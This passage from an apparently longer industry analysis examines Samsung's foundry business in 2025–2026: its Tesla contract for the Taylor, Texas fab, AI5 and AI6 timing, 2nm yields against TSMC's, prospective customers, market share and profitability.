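TechInsights read the contract as a sign of demand for US capacity rather than proof that Samsung had fixed its process. The dates support this reading, because Tesla signed before Samsung began mass production on its first 2nm process later in 2025. Tesla could not have seen yields from volume production, let alone from AI6, which was still years away. Taylor is also a short drive from Tesla's headquarters in Austin.

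Location alone can't explain Tesla's choice of Samsung, because TSMC has fabs in Arizona. Samsung badly needed a customer for its nearly empty building, so Tesla could ask for influence over production. TSMC had far more customers than it could serve and little reason to grant such influence. The DIGITIMES analysts Tsai and Hsiao called the deal a win-win alliance. A large outside order was worth more to Samsung's foundry than its dollar value, because so much of the foundry's work came from Samsung itself.

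Some reports have put the price below Samsung's cost. Neither company has published a price per wafer, and whether the contract loses money depends on which costs are included. EconoTimes expects Samsung to write off Taylor's equipment over five years, starting when the first chips reach customers. If that equipment cost $10 billion, the charge would be $2 billion a year, about as much as Tesla's average annual payment, before Samsung had paid for staff, materials or electricity. By that measure the contract could easily lose money. But Samsung had already spent heavily on the building, and an order that covers running costs and part of the equipment may still be better than leaving the fab empty. It would also give Samsung production experience to show future customers.

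### AI5 and AI6

When Musk announced the contract, Samsung was making Tesla's existing chip, AI4, and TSMC was due to make its successor, AI5. Tesla later split AI5 production between them. In April 2026 Musk wrote that Tesla had sent the design to both foundries, which would make slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently". Tesla is therefore paying for duplicate engineering that most chip designers avoid, but it can move AI5 orders between the two suppliers and has a fallback if Taylor runs late.

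Samsung's version took a few more months. In July James Kim, a principal engineer at Samsung Foundry, wrote on LinkedIn that AI5 had reached tape-out and that Samsung would make it at Taylor on its latest 2nm process. Kim deleted the post after news outlets picked it up, and Samsung declined to comment, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). Kim would presumably know, but the post was not a company announcement. The choice of 2nm was also a surprise, because many observers had expected Samsung to use it for Tesla only from AI6 onwards.

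Musk had already shown a prototype marked "KR 2613", which Nam interprets to mean that it was made in Korea in the thirteenth week of 2026. That was more than three months before Kim's post, so the prototype is weak evidence about the version planned for Taylor.

A tape-out comes well before production, although the headline on Nam's article describes Taylor as entering its "production phase". Tesla still has to test and approve sample chips before mass production can start. Once both versions are on sale, AI5 will allow a rare direct comparison of the two foundries, as Apple's A9 did in 2015 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 did in 2022. The comparison will be less clean if TSMC's version uses a different process generation.

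AI6 has reportedly slipped by about six months. Tom's Hardware links this to a delayed engineering run (a batch of test wafers) on Samsung's 2nm line, and expects volume production towards late 2027. Samsung has not confirmed the delay. On its October 2026 earnings call, it said a large 2nm customer would begin mass production of a new product in the second half of 2027, according to *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026). Samsung did not name the customer, but the timing fits AI6.

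### Taylor's start-up

Samsung held a ceremony in April 2026 to mark the arrival of equipment at Taylor. Reports conflict on when the fab started. On 16 September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that it had already started. A week earlier, *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (Wang, 2026) had said it was still moving towards trial operations. In November, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) put the trial runs in the second half of December, with commercial production to follow in 2027.

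The later date is much more believable. The Korea Herald's industry sources gave the same date, and in November Samsung was still installing equipment and hiring engineers for basic steps such as etching, along with instructors to train new staff. The September report may refer to tests on the first machines, but it is very unlikely to mean that Taylor was making chips for sale.

Samsung itself has said less. A spokesperson, Michele Glaze, confirmed in late October that the first fab should be fully operational by the end of 2026, and the company has said that production will increase in 2027, but it has not given a date for trial runs. The fab may not run its first trial wafers until the last two weeks of the year, in which case "fully operational" would be an overstatement unless it refers only to the building and its equipment. Even if Samsung meets that deadline, Taylor will have opened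 about two years late, and large-scale production will come later still.

EconoTimes, without naming a source, puts full-scale production in early 2027. This looks too optimistic, because Samsung told investors that use of its advanced lines would improve considerably in the second half of that year, when the large customer's new product arrives. Taylor might make some AI5 chips before then, if Tesla approves the samples in time.

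Press reports are also the source for the claim that Taylor is fully booked. If it is true, customers have reserved far more than Tesla's contractual minimum. Depending on the terms, however, a customer waiting for test results may be free to reduce its order if yields disappoint. The full 50,000 wafers a month would add considerably to US supply. Hunt estimated in 2022, before the AI boom, that 76,000 a month would meet all US demand for 2nm chips.

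Samsung has nevertheless committed to a second Taylor fab. It said in July that it would break ground by the end of 2026 and aim for mass production in 2030. *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로* (권, 2026) reports that work has begun, citing a construction-news account on LinkedIn. The building would cover about 2.7 million square feet, around 50 percent more than the first. Samsung is expanding before the first fab has shown that it can make 2nm chips at a good yield, but waiting for that evidence would probably make it miss its 2030 target.

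TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, about 130 kilometres from Taylor, to make chips at 2nm and below. It has applied for property tax relief worth an estimated $354 million, though 권 notes that it has not made a final decision. If Tesla chose Samsung largely for its capacity in Texas, a TSMC fab there would remove much of that advantage, and Samsung would have to compete on yield, performance and price.

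## 2nm production, new orders and the gap with TSMC, 2025 to 2026

Samsung has made 2nm chips at Hwaseong since 2025, so there is already some evidence of how its latest process compares with TSMC's.

### SF2, SF2P and TSMC's N2

SF2, Samsung's first 2nm process, is a modest refinement of SF3. The second version, SF2P, is a bigger improvement. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* gives SF2P's advertised gains over SF2. The table lists these alongside the figures Samsung published for SF2 in late 2025 and TSMC's figures for N2, its first 2nm process.

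| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SF2 | SF3 | 5% higher | 8% better efficiency | 5% smaller |
| Samsung SF2P | SF2 | 12% higher | 25% lower | 8% smaller |
| TSMC N2 | N3E (3nm) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | about 13% smaller |

Each company measures its 2nm process against its own earlier one, so the table shows how much each has improved but not whose 2nm is better. Samsung needs two steps, SF2 and SF2P, to match the gains TSMC makes in one. Together, those two steps offer about 18 percent more speed or 31 percent less power than SF3, in 13 percent less area. In 2023 Samsung had promised 12 percent more speed and 25 percent better power efficiency for SF2 alone, so those gains are arriving one version late, with SF2P.

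TSMC's first GAA process is well ahead of Samsung's third in density, according to TechInsights estimates from early 2025, even though Samsung started using GAA earlier. TechInsights estimated that N2's densest logic cells hold about 313 million transistors per square millimetre and SF2's about 231 million. Even if SF2P delivers its full 8 percent reduction in area, N2 would still be about 25 percent denser in these cells. The difference between finished products is smaller, because real chips also contain memory and other circuits that shrink less.

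### What the Exynos 2600 proved

The first SF2 product was Samsung's own flagship phone processor, the Exynos 2600, which went on sale in some Galaxy S26 models in early 2026, before any device with a TSMC 2nm chip. Samsung's first 3nm chip had been for Bitcoin mining, but at 2nm Samsung could make enough flagship processors for part of its main phone range.

Samsung's lead over TSMC was short and owed much to the timing of phone launches. TSMC began volume production of N2 in late 2025, but Apple, its biggest phone customer, releases new iPhones in September, while Samsung launches the Galaxy S early in the year. TSMC was earning revenue from 2nm by the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

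鲍 notes that some reviewers found the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest Snapdragon for the same tasks. TSMC makes that Snapdragon on a 3nm process, so Samsung's newer node did not make the Exynos more efficient. But the two chips have different designs, so this is weaker evidence than the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 comparison. Samsung also added a copper block to the Exynos package, which cut the package's resistance to heat flow by 30 percent. This helps the phone shed heat but does not reduce the power the transistors draw.

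Being first brought Samsung little commercial benefit, because the customer was another part of Samsung and the power tests revived an old complaint about its processes. But producing chips for the phones in volume gave Samsung a chance to find and fix defects, which probably helped its yields.

### Reported 2nm yields

Neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes its 2nm yield. The fullest series of yield figures for Samsung comes from unnamed industry sources in a ChosunBiz report of 28 September 2026. The investment bank KeyBanc estimated both foundries' yields in July 2025.

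| Period | Samsung 2nm | TSMC 2nm | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About 30% | – | ChosunBiz, via 鲍 |
| July 2025 | About 40% | About 65% | KeyBanc |
| January 2026 | 50–59% | – | ChosunBiz, via 鲍 |
| August 2026 | About 55% | – | ChosunBiz, via 鲍; also Tom's Hardware |
| Late September 2026 | Nearly 60% | – | ChosunBiz, via 鲍 |

Another press report from 2025 put Samsung's yield at about 20 percent. Estimates for that year therefore range from 20 to 40 percent, and the steady climb in the table comes partly from one newspaper's retrospective account. The August figures may not be independent either, since ChosunBiz described 55 percent as the market's existing estimate.

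The reports do not name the chip. They most likely refer to the Exynos 2600, the only SF2 product known to have been in volume production throughout 2026. If so, they are a poor guide to the yield of a large AI processor. By the simple yield formula, 60 percent on a phone-sized die corresponds to only 13 percent on a 4-square-centimetre die with no spare circuits.

Raising yield from 30 to 60 percent is still a substantial improvement. It means eliminating nearly 60 percent of killer defects, and 60 percent was the reported threshold for mass production that SF3 had missed in 2024. In August Tom's Hardware judged 55 percent too low for Samsung to run its advanced processes profitably. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive described N2's yield only as "good". It has very probably risen since KeyBanc's estimate, because TSMC has run far more wafers, so Samsung may not have closed much of the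 gap.

Samsung said on its October 2026 earnings call that it was still stabilising its 2nm yield, 권 reports. ChosunBiz's sources say Samsung's engineers have turned to heat and power use, especially how much these vary between chips in a customer's product. The share of chips that a customer can use may therefore be below 60 percent.

### Possible causes and the 1.4nm delay

One proposed cause of the low yields is Samsung's limited use of pellicles, thin films that keep particles off the mask. If a particle lands on an unprotected mask, the machine prints its shadow in the same place at every exposure. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, enough for about eight phone processor dies. A single badly placed particle can therefore ruin one die in eight on every wafer until engineers find it and clean the mask. If the dies are so large that only two fit in an exposure, it can ruin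 half of them.

Pellicles also slow production. Chipmakers print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which almost every material absorbs. The mask is a mirror, so the light crosses the pellicle twice, and a film that passes 90 percent of the light on each pass delivers only 81 percent. Exposures therefore take longer, and each machine processes fewer wafers. A foundry can go without pellicles if it inspects its masks often enough, but it risks ruining many wafers between inspections.

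Pellicles are unlikely to be the main explanation. Samsung also uses extreme ultraviolet light at 4nm, the process it uses for the base die of its HBM4 memory. It says that die achieved the best yield in the foundry's history for such an early stage of production (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). The comparison is imperfect because a base die is simpler than a phone processor and 4nm is a mature process. But the 4nm result suggests most of the trouble is specific to the newer processes, such as the difficulty of making nanosheets uniform. Samsung also has few 2nm products to learn from until Tesla's chips arrive.

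Samsung has also delayed the planned start of 1.4nm production from 2027 to 2029, as Tom's Hardware has reported. TSMC plans its equivalent, A14, for 2028. A May 2026 summary by S&P Global (2026) describes Samsung's 1.4nm work as "on track", presumably for the later date. By October, some customers had committed to developing test chips on the process, according to 권.

The delay means Samsung is giving up its attempt to reach the next node before TSMC, but it is probably sensible. A third process with poor yields would harm Samsung's reputation more than a late one, and Samsung's engineers are already stretched. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* that in July 2026 Samsung was considering outsourcing design work on a Google chip because 2nm demand was using up its own staff.

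### Which orders are real

Samsung said in October 2025 that its foundry had taken record quarterly orders, led by large 2nm orders (Financial News). The Tesla contract fell in that quarter and probably accounts for much of the record. Samsung expected its number of 2nm projects to more than double in 2026. That number is growing from a small base, and it counts every chip design equally, whether it is a test project or a chip that will fill a production line.

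| Chip or customer | Process | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 base dies for Samsung's memory business | 4nm | In production |
| Exynos 2600 for Samsung phones | 2nm | In production |
| Nvidia's Groq chip | 4nm | Confirmed |
| Image sensors for Apple | Older process | Apple confirmed the partnership, press reports identified the product |
| Broadcom, several projects | 2nm in press reports | Samsung confirmed talks |
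| Qualcomm phone processor | 2nm | Reported talks |
| Part of a Google AI processor | 2nm in press reports | Reported talks |
| Anthropic AI chip | 2nm | Reported order |
| AMD | 2nm | Reported talks |
| Amazon and Google server processors | 2nm | Reported to be under consideration |

Apart from Tesla's, the best-documented orders either are not for 2nm chips or come from Samsung itself. Nvidia's Groq chip, which runs trained AI models, is an important outside order, but it uses a 4nm FinFET process. It may be the AI processor that Samsung planned to start mass-producing at 4nm in the fourth quarter of 2026 for an unnamed large customer. Apple's order is for a plant in Austin that does not make leading-edge chips. The order shows that Apple will buy from Samsung again, but not that it trusts Samsung to make an iPhone's main processor.

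Samsung also says it has won 2nm orders from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, but it did not name them (Baburajan, 2026, *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). Google is a plausible candidate. In June The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Google was negotiating for Samsung to make a component that connects its next AI processor to memory. TSMC would still make the main computing part, according to AsiaOne's *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip* (2026). This would be a cautious way for Google to try a second foundry, because TSMC would still make the part that matters most for speed and power. However, a faulty Samsung component could still delay the whole processor.

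Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for other companies, is the strongest of the remaining prospects. Kang Suk-chae, an executive vice-president at the foundry, said on the July 2026 earnings call that it was in talks with Broadcom on multiple projects (Chen, 2026, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). Broadcom's orders were still only "potential" by October, and Liang (2026) argued in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that they depended on yield and steady output at Taylor.

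Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* that the two companies had expanded their 2nm talks by September but had not settled price, yield or process optimisation. Zafar (2026) reports in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had signed up as a customer, but the report relies on unnamed sources and neither company has confirmed it.

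The newest reports concern Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3, the main processors for their own servers. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2 December 2026) reported that both companies were considering Samsung. TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026), published three days earlier, gives more detail but relies on Wccftech's summary of an Economy Tribune report. Both chips are due in the second half of 2027. TSMC will probably make them first, and Samsung would not receive volume orders until 2028. Amazon and Google would then have to pay for a second version of each design, as Tesla is doing with AI5.

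### TSMC's shortage and Samsung's progress

Customers have a strong reason to consider other foundries. TSMC's 4nm, 5nm and 3nm lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, and industry sources say customers have reserved its 2nm capacity until 2028. TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, compared with $20,000 for 3nm, and gives no discounts even to large customers (鲍).

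TecStudio cites an industry estimate that TSMC could fall short of 3nm demand by about 600,000 wafers in 2026. That is 50,000 a month, equal to the full planned capacity of Taylor's first fab. At $20,000 each, those wafers would bring in $12 billion, nearly as much as Samsung Foundry's annual revenue. Samsung could not take most of this work, because customers designed the chips for TSMC, but it could grow quickly by winning a small part of the next-generation orders TSMC can't fill.

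The shortage has already helped Samsung's older processes. In July Samsung said that its lines at 8nm and below had reached maximum utilisation, and it attributed its improved profitability to higher prices as well as better yields (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "파운드리 흑자전환 가까운 시일 내 가능*). Better 2nm yields cannot explain full 8nm lines, and Samsung could hardly have raised prices if customers had plenty of alternatives. Demand for Samsung's 4nm base dies, however, comes from the AI boom rather than from customers whom TSMC turned away.

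At 2nm, Samsung's own progress matters more than TSMC's shortage. TSMC's 3nm shortage in 2024 brought no large customers back to Samsung, whose reported yield was then about 20 percent. Two years later the yield is much higher and several large customers are negotiating with Samsung. The shortage has also become worse, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a shortage at TSMC does not help Samsung until Samsung's process works reasonably well. The Qualcomm talks also suggest this, because yield is still an obstacle even though TSMC's order books are full.

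Samsung can make up for only part of the yield gap by charging less. Suppose TSMC yields 80 percent on a phone-sized die and Samsung 60 percent. If TSMC charges $30,000 per wafer, Samsung would have to charge less than $22,500 for its working dies to be cheaper, even if both versions of the chip were the same size. For a 4-square-centimetre die with no spare circuits, it would have to charge less than about $9,500. Phone chips and small components of AI processors are therefore more promising orders for Samsung than large AI dies. A customer that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC may accept a higher cost per chip, but it has less reason to once TSMC adds capacity.

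Samsung also has to compete with Intel to be the second source. Intel's 18A process, roughly comparable to 2nm, is in volume production for its own laptop chips but has attracted little outside business. Intel reportedly hopes to win large customers with its next process, 14A, after 2027 (鲍). Samsung would start taking volume orders from Amazon and Google in the same period.

### Market share

None of this has yet stopped the fall in Samsung's market share. The research firm TrendForce estimates foundry revenue every quarter, and the figures in the last two rows come from its *Consumer Electronics and AI Product Launches Lift 3Q25 Top-10 Foundry Revenue* (2025) and its September 2026 report.

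| Quarter | Samsung revenue | Samsung share | TSMC share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $3.69 billion | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Q3 2024 | $3.36 billion | 9.3% | 64.9% |
| Q3 2025 | $3.18 billion | 6.8% | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.26 billion | 5.9% | 72.5% |

Samsung's share more than halved, but its revenue fell by only 12 percent. These figures imply that the market grew from about $30 billion to $55 billion a quarter. If Samsung's revenue had stayed at $3.69 billion, its share would still have dropped to 6.7 percent. About nine-tenths of the decline in share therefore came from growth at other foundries, mostly TSMC. Samsung still missed nearly all of the largest expansion in the industry's history.

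China's largest foundry, SMIC, is close behind Samsung, with 5.4 percent of the foundry market and just over $3 billion in revenue. Its revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose 1.8 percent, and one more quarter at those rates would put SMIC ahead. SMIC's growth came mainly from older processes, so overtaking Samsung in revenue would not make it a rival for 2nm orders.

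Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, estimates a higher share for Samsung, 7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and about the same in the second. Its estimates also show a decline, from 10 percent in the second quarter of 2024. According to a footnote, Counterpoint's earlier figures include work for Samsung's own logic chips. This and rounding probably account for at least part of the difference from TrendForce's figures. TrendForce probably counts some internal work too, because Samsung's own chips may make up half of the foundry's demand, and leaving them all out would put the two estimates much further apart.

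### Has the foundry returned to profit?

Forecasts in 2026 of when Samsung's foundry would return to profit differed by about two years. TechNews' *台積電產能滿載轉單效應浮現，三星晶圓代工部門預計第三季轉虧為盈* (2026), citing the Chosun Ilbo, reported on 8 June that the foundry could make a profit as early as the third quarter, its first since 2022. Four days later the foundry's head, Han Jin-man, told staff that a profit would be difficult even in 2027 and that he hoped for one in 2028 (Edaily's *삼성 한진만 "내년까지 적자... 2028년 흑자 기대* (2026)). 고's *삼성 파운드리·LSI 흑자전환 난망···경영진도 보수적으로 본다* (2026) lists new staff bonuses, slow restructuring and immature technology among the reasons for the delay.

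At the end of July Samsung told investors that a profit was possible "in the near term", but would not give a date. Managers have reason to sound cautious to staff who want bonuses and hopeful to shareholders, so the truth may lie between the two statements. But Han's is more specific and fits the timing of Tesla's AI6, which should not reach large volumes until late 2027.

The foundry most likely still lost money in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung reported on 29 October that the foundry's revenue and profitability had improved, but it publishes no separate accounts for the business. Analysts estimated that the foundry and System LSI both made losses, according to 권. Memory earned 140.7 trillion won of the chip division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue, leaving about 6.4 trillion for the foundry and System LSI. Their estimated combined loss of 1.5 trillion won was almost a quarter of that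 revenue.

Samsung expected foundry revenue to grow by at least 10 percent in the fourth quarter. Baburajan attributes the expected growth to new mobile chips, memory-related work and 4nm AI processors. The new mobile product uses the second-generation 2nm process and is probably the Exynos 2700, which System LSI is preparing for production. If so, much of the growth would come from Samsung's own chips. Large outside orders for 2nm are still at least several months away.
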